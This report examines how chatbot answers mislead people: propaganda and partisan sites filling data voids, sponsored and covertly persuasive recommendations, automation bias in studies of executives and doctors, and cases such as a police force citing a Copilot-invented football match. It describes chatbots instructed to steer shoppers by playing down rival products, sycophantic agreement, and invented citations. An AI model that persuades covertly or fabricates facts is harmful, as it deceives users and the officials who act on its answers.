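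One such test, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, had a very different result. In April 2025, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 described the claim as unverified or disputed, but about a third of the 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gave it more credit than it deserved.

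Almost all the citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than questions about well-known falsehoods. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were running into "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have written little or nothing. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

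The choice of questions explains only part of the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report and produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among those 160, the rate for those questions would have been 13 per cent, well below NewsGuard's 33 per cent. The second audit used fewer chatbots and only some of NewsGuard's questions, and most people never ask about subjects like a laboratory in Armenia, so neither percentage is a good estimate of what ordinary users see.

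Because Pravda mostly copies other outlets, a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may also have found that claim elsewhere. The number of articles the network publishes doesn't show how many of them a model was trained on. Pravda's content can also reach models indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports finding Pravda links on Wikipedia, which developers use heavily for training.

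The two explanations also partly overlap. When propagandists invent an event, no reputable journalist has written about it yet, so every new fabrication begins in a data void. Lawfare describes how a story that has spread across enough fringe sites can then fill that void when a chatbot searches for it. The April audit shows that this works rarely and mostly on obscure subjects. It doesn't rule out deliberate attempts, and its researchers accept that someone can create a data void on purpose.

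More recent evidence about chatbots is fairly reassuring. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, half of them worded as if the falsehood were true. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. These summaries may be the bigger problem, since many more people see them than ask a chatbot about foreign affairs.

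### Campaign sites that look like local news

Domestic partisans can use the same gaps. Few reporters cover a typical race for the US House of Representatives, so a site devoted to one race can easily become one of the best matches for a question about it. Journalists call partisan sites that pose as local newspapers "pink slime".

In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts described an audit of this problem in a Politico magazine article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right, had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 81 of 168 answers (48.2 per cent). ChatGPT did so most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8 per cent), and Grok least often, in seven of 24 (29.2 per cent). Only one of the 168 answers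 mentioned that the source was partisan.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish much more. The analysts chose subjects the sites had covered, so the figure of nearly half does not apply to election questions in general. An answer can cite one of these sites for an accurate fact, such as a candidate's voting record, but the voter can't tell from the answer that a campaign's allies may have selected the facts.

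NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited one of these websites in an answer about an election. Less than two weeks before the vote, reporters asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. It listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann. It was one of 37 similar sites, most of which promoted Democrats. NPR couldn't find out who ran them, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement. McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, but a voter who saw a newspaper's name beneath the answer would have believed that an independent reporter had compared the candidates.

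### Sponsored answers

Advertisers can pay for a place near the answer. Google brought adverts to its AI summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). As of May 2026, the companies' documents described a cautious approach. ChatGPT's adverts appeared below the answers for some users of its free and Go plans, while Google's could appear above, below and in some markets inside the summary (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions. By contrast, the most popular search engines have policies against letting advertisers influence the searches they suggest (*Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, 2025).

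An experiment at Princeton University tested what happens when the chatbot itself promotes products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Their software randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so a shopper unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. Some shoppers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

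| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Shoppers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

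Each shopper's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across shoppers. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 22.3 per cent of shoppers said they noticed any bias.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. But when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, about 34 more shoppers in every 100 chose a sponsored book than when it described books neutrally. The labels and warning reduced this effect only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that labels show shoppers which books are sponsored but don't help them recognize the chatbot's arguments as part of the promotion.

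The models rarely made things up. They wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, related it to the shopper's tastes, and added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Playing down the other books was more closely associated with success than praising the sponsored one, but the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately, so they can't be sure which worked.

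Shoppers didn't seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else, and learning about the sponsorship lowered that rate by only about 5 percentage points. Many of them may have been happy with either book. The same technique could do more damage with a pension or a medicine, which people are less able to judge, but the experiment didn't test such choices. The adverts that companies officially describe are also closer to the neutral listing, which had little effect, but companies could switch to the persuasive version just by changing the model's instructions.

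Users can partly counter an operator's influence. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, gently nudged by the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A short request from the user, such as one for a comparison table, largely undid this. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, users must first suspect that there are alternatives to compare.

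### What is new

Newspaper owners have always been able to tell editors what to print, governments have pressured broadcasters, and search engines change what most of a country finds when they adjust their rankings. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs". Chatbots also have a smaller political audience than older media. The Weidenbaum Center's *Where Americans get and trust political information* reports that traditional outlets were still the leading source of political information in an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. In September 2026, about one in five American voters said they consulted chatbots about elections, according to Tech Times UK.

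The biggest change is that steering is harder for outsiders to notice. All of a newspaper's readers see the same front page, and rivals can criticise it and keep a copy. Anyone can record a broadcast, and in countries such as Britain a regulator can penalise a channel for biased news. A chatbot gives each answer in private and words it differently each time, so two neighbours who get slanted answers have nothing obvious to compare. A researcher has to collect hundreds of answers to find a pattern that a critic could point to in one edition of a newspaper.

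Chatbots also remove clues that readers use to judge a source. A page of search results shows the Kalamazoo Beacon and an established newspaper as separate links, and a curious voter might open both. A chatbot can combine material from both into one paragraph with a single voice. Newspaper adverts are set apart in boxes, but a chatbot can recommend a sponsor's product in the same voice it uses for everything else. It can also learn what a customer wants and respond to their doubts, which a newspaper advert can't do.

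A newspaper can print a correction that readers of the original article may see. When Microsoft stopped Bing from summarising answers to the questions NPR had sent, it protected everyone who asked them later, but people who had already read the wrong summary would have had no way of knowing that anything had changed.

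## Do people in organisations catch wrong outputs before acting on them?

In an organisation, several people may read a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone acts on it, whereas at home usually only the person who asked sees it. The officer who asked the question can look for a source, her manager can query her memo, and a committee member can ask where a figure came from. How much protection this gives depends on how often they notice a mistake.

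Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, long before language models existed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. People can also miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an error of omission. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military traced such failures to how people divide their limited attention. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good machine advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Riley described both problems in 1997, calling too much reliance on automation "misuse" and too little "disuse".

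### Why mistakes get past readers

Checking takes up the time that the model was supposed to save. Suppose a model drafts a planning officer's memo in five minutes, and writing it herself would take an hour. The draft contains 20 factual claims, and finding a source for each takes three minutes. If she checks them all, the memo takes 65 minutes, longer than writing it herself. If one claim in 50 is false, about two drafts in three contain no false claims, so her checking usually finds nothing. She also does all the work of checking, while most of the harm from a mistake falls on other people.

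Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* that models make company reports easier to process in financial analysis, but that the hard part may then become judging the models' output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify, which would mean that they check least carefully when a mistake would be hardest to spot later.

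A busy manager reads a muddled memo more closely, because its author may have been careless with the facts too. Language models write polished prose even when their facts are wrong, so the manager loses that warning. Harvard Business School lists overtrusting polished outputs among the risks in its discussion of a field experiment with management consultants. Polished prose could plausibly make automation bias worse than it was with older machines, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

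When several people handle a document, each can assume that someone else has checked it. Three readers who each catch half of the false claims that reach them would let one in eight through, but half would get through if the second and third readers relied on the first. *Generative AI and Organisational Collective Intelligence*, a conceptual paper, suggests that staff sometimes treat a task labelled "AI-recommended" as provisional, so nobody takes ownership of it. Giving the software a job title may add to the confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that in a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals, nearly a third of managers described AI as a teammate or employee. The researchers warned against treating these tools as staff.

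### One claim in four documents

The invented case of the council and the forest can also show how a false claim becomes harder to check as it moves through an office. A planning officer asks a chatbot whether bats roost in the forest. The chatbot answers that a 2021 survey appears to have found no roosts, though no such survey took place, and suggests confirming this with the county ecologist.

The officer writes in her memo, "A 2021 survey found no bat roosts." She leaves out "appears" and the advice to ask the ecologist. She doesn't mention the chatbot either, just as she wouldn't normally name the search engine she used. Her manager condenses six memos into a briefing for councillors and writes, "Surveys show no bats on the site." He has turned one survey into several and treated a lack of roosts in the forest as a lack of bats, although bats may feed where they don't roost. After the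 vote, the decision notice reads, "The council is satisfied that the development will not harm protected species."

The survey would have been easiest to check at the start, when the officer had a date to search for and a suggestion about whom to ask. Someone who reads only the decision notice doesn't know that the conclusion depends on a survey, or that the survey came from a chatbot. A councillor who compares the briefing with the memo may mistake their agreement for confirmation from a second source. An invented football match got into a West Midlands Police report in a broadly similar way.

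Offices lost track of sources before they had chatbots, because summaries leave things out. But a manager could ask a colleague who misremembered a real survey which one he meant. When a claim comes from a chatbot, the record may be a conversation that the user has closed and can't reproduce exactly. Mistakes could also spread without anyone copying text by hand. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that when AI agents carry out a business process, a mistaken judgment can feed into further plans and actions.

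### What happens when the chatbot is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. They gave 359 people seven questions of a type where the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

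The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and gave the other 238 an optional chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was correct and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

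The second figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People who worked alone got only 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones, which is 14.3 points lower than working alone. People opened the chatbot in about 53 per cent of cases. If wrong advice affected only those cases, it replaced a right answer in about 27 per cent of them. That is still a lot, but it is about a third of the headline figure.

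Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy, from 45.8 to about 51 per cent, because its correct answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. This result depends on the use of trick questions, which most people get wrong on their own. On work that staff normally do well, the same chatbot would probably have lowered their accuracy.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. In an office, readers have less reason to recheck a document when its author is confident in it.

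Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts a model's answer with little scrutiny and stops working one out for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task, such as long division, and keeps thinking about the rest. The experiments didn't observe this difference directly. The researchers counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer. That includes anyone who had already thought of ten cents before the chatbot gave the same answer, and anyone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

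In a second experiment, a time limit made the chatbot more useful when it was right but made its wrong answers harder to catch. Half of the participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when it was wrong was 20.4 per cent without the time limit and 12.1 per cent with it. When the chatbot was right, users with the time limit scored 71.3 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for people who answered under the same limit without the chatbot.

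The third experiment tested whether people check more carefully when mistakes matter to them. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. The table gives the share of questions people answered correctly, whether or not they opened the chatbot.

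| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Monetary rewards and feedback helped everyone, including people given wrong advice. But those people still scored about 19 points lower than motivated people without a chatbot. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more, because the same people received both. Few offices could provide such feedback. A planning officer may not learn for years, if ever, that a sentence in a memo was false.

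Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even when people had an incentive to be accurate. The study used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect might differ with a more reliable adviser. In an organisation, saying "I don't know" often leads someone to call a specialist, and a confident wrong answer can stop that from happening.

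### Executives and doctors

The participants in those experiments had no professional reason to know the answers, so people who make decisions for a living might be harder to mislead.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. The participants looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what it would be in a month. Some then consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone, while others discussed the question in small groups without ChatGPT. Everyone then made a second forecast. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who had talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, while the other participants' forecasts became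 more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

The finding about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because all 300 forecasts concerned one share price on one date. If Nvidia had surged that month, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate. The change in optimism doesn't depend on what the price did, and it fits other evidence. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts extend recent price trends too far, are overoptimistic and understate uncertainty. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data. The executives who used it apparently didn't correct for any of this, whereas a few minutes of discussion with colleagues made the other group more cautious.

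Many of the randomised trials with professionals come from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers. In one trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the group given flawed advice must have scored about 28 points lower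 on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

Experience helps people catch wrong outputs, but even experts often miss them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. The experiment didn't involve a language model, so it shows how experts respond to machine advice in general.

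In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from a model that had searched medical texts and cited what it found. Before making a final choice, the doctors judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

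In 48 cases the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors abandoned the right answer in two of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and some of the wrong answers with apparent support may simply have been more plausible. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians often doubt language models because the models don't show what evidence led to a diagnosis. Adding citations addresses that complaint, and may persuade the readers who are otherwise most likely to object.

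The same doctors ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In 61 of the 171 cases where the doctor was initially wrong and the model was right, the doctor's final answer was still wrong. The published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. A doctor who accepted every answer without reading the sources would therefore have scored about five percentage points higher than these doctors did after careful consideration.

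An earlier trial supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 did score higher in a later trial on patient care, but they took more time.

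Trials with planted errors may also exaggerate how much professionals defer at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial that looked for signs of physicians copying a chatbot's assessments in real consultations. A program trained to identify which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help did barely better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a serious error, since they may have mostly ignored the chatbot.

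None of these trials reproduces the council's situation. The doctors in the trial by Chanda and colleagues wrote down their own answer before they saw the model's, so any disagreement was obvious. An officer who starts from a model's draft has no answer of her own to compare it with, and a councillor who reads the briefing may not know that a model was involved. Both are probably less likely than those doctors to catch a mistake.

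### Is it rational to follow the model?

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because the system may be better at the task. Models already outperform people at some professional judgments. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that models beat people in a contest of strategic foresight, though Csaszar, one of the researchers, cautioned that the experiment covered only one setting.

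Suppose an officer has to settle 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The model is right 95 per cent of the time and she is right 80 per cent of the time. She would make 200 mistakes on her own and 50 if she accepted every answer the model gave, so she does better by accepting them all. But all 50 mistakes then go into the files, and nothing in how she works will remove them.

She might try to remove some by rejecting answers that look wrong to her. Let c be the share of wrong answers she rejects and f the share of right answers she rejects by mistake. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one and vice versa, so her error rate is

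0.05(1 − c) + 0.95f.

If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a user who questions its answers will have an error rate below 5 per cent only if the share of right answers she rejects is less than one-nineteenth of the share of wrong answers she catches. If she catches half of the wrong answers, she can reject only about 2.6 per cent of the right ones. The participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 20.2 per cent of wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of right ones. At those rates, her error rate would be about 11 per cent, more than twice what it would be if she never questioned the model. People who follow a chatbot in a laboratory may be applying a habit that works well with more reliable models.

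Her own judgment can still be useful if she treats disagreement as a reason to investigate. Suppose she answers each question before she sees the model's answer, and her mistakes are independent of the model's. They will disagree on 230 questions. The model will be right on 190 of these and she will be right on 40, so she shouldn't overrule it on her judgment alone. But if she refers all 230 to a specialist who always finds the truth, the errors fall from 50 to the ten that she and the model both made. To achieve this, she has to answer all 1,000 questions herself and the specialist has to examine 230. That could be worthwhile for decisions about medicines or prison sentences, but hardly for routine letters.

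The argument for deference also assumes that the model is equally reliable on every question. Suppose 900 of the questions are routine and the model gets 98 per cent of them right, while the other 100 are unusual and it gets 68 per cent right. Its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent. If the officer is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds, she could raise accuracy to 96.2 per cent by following the model on the routine questions and trusting herself on the unusual ones, but she would have to recognise which questions are unusual. If she follows the model on everything, people with unusual cases get a wrong decision about one time in three, even though the office's overall error rate is 5 per cent.

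## What has happened when organisations acted on model outputs?

On 16 October 2025, supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv learned that they couldn't attend their team's match at Aston Villa in Birmingham three weeks later. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. The force's justification came to include a match that never took place, which a member of staff had found using Microsoft's Copilot. Much more is known about this case than about most others because MPs, inspectors and the police watchdog have investigated it.

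### How an invented match got into a police report

The decision formally belonged to Birmingham City Council, which took advice from a Safety Advisory Group, a panel that discusses risks at sports grounds. The police sent officers to its meetings. In British police forces, a gold commander sets the strategy for such events, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders carry it out.

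In a letter to MPs, Craig Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, dated the mistake to 5 September 2025, when an intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

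The manager emailed the result to the silver commander, who put it in his plan. The manager also mentioned it at the first gold meeting on 17 September. Seven weeks after the search, the force included it in a written report to the Safety Advisory Group.

A call to the Metropolitan Police would probably have exposed the error, because the force would have had a record of how Maccabi's fans behaved if they had been in London two years earlier. When an MP asked Guildford why nobody had contacted the Met, Guildford said he believed it was because the information about the match was irrelevant.

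The false answer also took the place of a useful one. Mann said Maccabi's last match in Britain had really been against Chelsea, with about 3,000 Maccabi fans present, and that the club had earlier played at Stoke. He thought there would be police reports on both matches. Guildford confirmed that his force hadn't asked the police in either place about them.

### Which claims came before the decision

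The force's account of events in Amsterdam mattered much more than the West Ham match. Violence had broken out there in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. West Midlands Police at first planned to admit Maccabi's fans to the Birmingham match, but changed its position after a chief inspector spoke to Dutch commanders online on 1 October 2025. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector typed up his handwritten notes eight days later and threw the originals away.

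*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), by the head of the police inspectorate, compares what the force told the group on different dates. The silver commander's spoken briefing on 7 October was broadly accurate, although a colleague got the number of burned Palestinian flags wrong. Someone had challenged the idea of excluding away fans, so on 9 October the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter containing several inaccurate statements.

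On 16 October, police briefed the group again without repeating those inaccuracies, and the group decided on the ban. After strong public criticism, the chair asked for a written report so that the group could reconsider the ban on 24 October. That report repeated false claims from the letter and added others, and the group upheld the ban.

| Claim by the police | Earliest documented date | What inspectors found |
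|---|---|---|
| Maccabi fans burned Palestinian flags | 7 October | One report of someone trying to burn one flag |
| People were thrown into the river | 10 October | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| The disorder targeted Muslim communities | 10 October | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | 24 October | The force had conflated several sources and stated the result as fact |
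| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | 24 October | One report of an assault on one driver |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | 24 October | The Dutch police said 1,200 |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | 24 October | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | 24 October | No such match took place |

Some false claims about Amsterdam had therefore reached the chair before the decision, while the group heard about the West Ham match only afterwards. The official accounts quote only parts of the 10 October letter, so the letter may also have contained some of the claims that the table dates to 24 October. Cooke says that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds on 16 October, even though nobody repeated them aloud.

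The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) attributes a larger role to AI than the inspectorate did. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The report says some of the questionable information in the 10 October letter came from an AI search, but it doesn't identify which claims.

People seem to have made some of these mistakes without using a language model. The Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about a different match, in Paris. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption" by the silver commander about how many officers would be needed over several days. The report also claimed that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had targeted Muslim communities. Mann thought someone had reached a figure like this by adding about 400 fans who were in a casino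 to a group of 50 to 70 who had caused trouble.

The force already had the information to correct several of these claims, because it had assessed official Dutch reports that described who went into the canal and how many officers were hurt. But not all the material in the 24 October report had gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare it. The experiments on checking suggest that people often miss a model's mistakes. In this case, the organisation also bypassed the staff whose job was to catch them.

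### Denial, correction and misconduct notices

Guildford and his assistant chief constable appeared before MPs on 1 December 2025. Guildford defended the force's account of Amsterdam and repeated that people had been thrown into the river. He admitted that citing the West Ham match was an error but blamed "social media scraping". He replied "No, not at all" when an MP suggested that someone had done an AI search.

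He was more definite at a second hearing on 6 January. "We do not use AI," he said, as quoted in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban*, explaining that an officer had "basically Googled" Maccabi's earlier matches. He had also told the inspectors that the force did not use AI. Another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford learned of this on 9 January, four months after the search, and wrote to correct his evidence three days later.

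The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he hadn't intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot before he gave evidence. It understood that others in the force knew by 6 January, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Evidence from the force suggested that Copilot had been used without authorisation. Someone who breaks a rule by using a model has a reason to keep quiet about it, which makes the source of a mistake harder to trace.

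Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told Parliament on 14 January that she no longer had confidence in the chief constable, according to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates. Only the local police and crime commissioner had the power to dismiss him. He had retired by the time the committee reported in February.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct opened an investigation in January. On 26 August, IOPC (2026) announced that it had served notices telling five people that they were under investigation. It is investigating a senior officer, a member of staff and Guildford for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The member of staff allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

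The group first decided on the ban eight days before the 24 October report. The report, which the watchdog says "underpinned" the ban, can therefore only have supported the decision to keep it.

### Would the ban have happened without Copilot?

The invented match almost certainly didn't cause the ban. When the match came up at the gold meeting on 17 September, the force was still planning to admit Maccabi's fans. The passage Mann read to MPs mentioned no trouble at the match, so it gave the force no reason to ban them.

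The ban was already likely before the 10 October letter, which limited the effect the false claims about Amsterdam could have had. On 8 October, the national football policing unit told the Home Office that the group's working assumption was that no away fans would attend. The group had other reasons to be nervous. Police had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were talking about arming themselves, and the force remembered serious disorder when the Polish club Legia Warsaw visited in 2023. West Midlands Police's undated *CC Letter to Sarah Jones MP* described the Dutch call as one part of a wider intelligence picture.

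The Dutch police did say during that call that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. They later explained that they meant the confrontation between Maccabi fans and local people, not just the fans' behaviour. A British officer who heard only the remark could have reached an unfair conclusion without using Copilot.

However, the official accounts don't record when someone asked Copilot about Amsterdam. If it was before 8 October, the answer may have helped to change the force's mind. The chair had also asked for more justification because of a challenge, and the exaggerated letter may have helped to overcome that challenge. The ban would probably have happened anyway, but the public evidence isn't enough to be certain.

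Cooke attributed the force's mistakes to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes. He found that it affected how the force reached its recommendation and how strongly it made the case, and the committee agreed. Mahmood pointed out that the force consulted the Dutch police but not those in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble.

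Confirmation bias and automation bias may both have contributed, but they are different explanations. Automation bias depends on a machine having supplied the claim, whereas someone affected by confirmation bias might have believed the same claim from a newspaper. The invented match didn't support the ban, so a failure to check a routine-looking answer explains its acceptance better than confirmation bias does. The claims about Amsterdam fit Cooke's explanation well. A sycophantic model could have strengthened the bias by agreeing with a leading question, but the official reports don't quote the queries, so it isn't known whether this happened.

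Cooke and the committee differ slightly on whether politics influenced the ban. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent influenced individual officers. The committee found no evidence of a conspiracy but couldn't rule out political pressure, partly because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the Safety Advisory Group. Such pressure, if there was any, would be another reason to think the ban didn't depend on Copilot.

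The false information may have changed the stated reasons for the ban more than the ban itself. An accurate report could still have recommended keeping the fans away, partly to protect them from people in Birmingham. But in interviews the force focused on the fans' past behaviour, and the silver commander told officers working at the match that the decision was made specifically because of that behaviour. The public and those officers therefore heard much more about the danger the fans posed than the danger they faced. Even if the fans would have been banned anyway, this damaged the force's relationship with Birmingham's Jewish community.

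### A consultancy, two courts and a health report

Three other well-known cases from 2025 also involve invented material, but in two of them the evidence that people used a model is stronger than the evidence that the model changed a decision. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee for a report it wrote for a government department on the system that penalises welfare claimants, after an academic noticed references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used GPT-4o. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

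Keeping the same recommendations after finding false references is less reassuring than it sounds. The false references did little harm if the recommendations rested on other evidence, but readers may then wonder why the report cited those sources.

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, including quotations that didn't appear in the sources. Senator Chuck Grassley released letters that October in which the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate's faulty order, which temporarily blocked a state law, had legal force until he replaced it.

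Courts are better placed than most organisations to catch such mistakes. The losing side's lawyers have a strong reason to read the ruling closely and can look up every case it cites. A planning applicant who receives a two-page refusal may not have the money or the information to check it as thoroughly.

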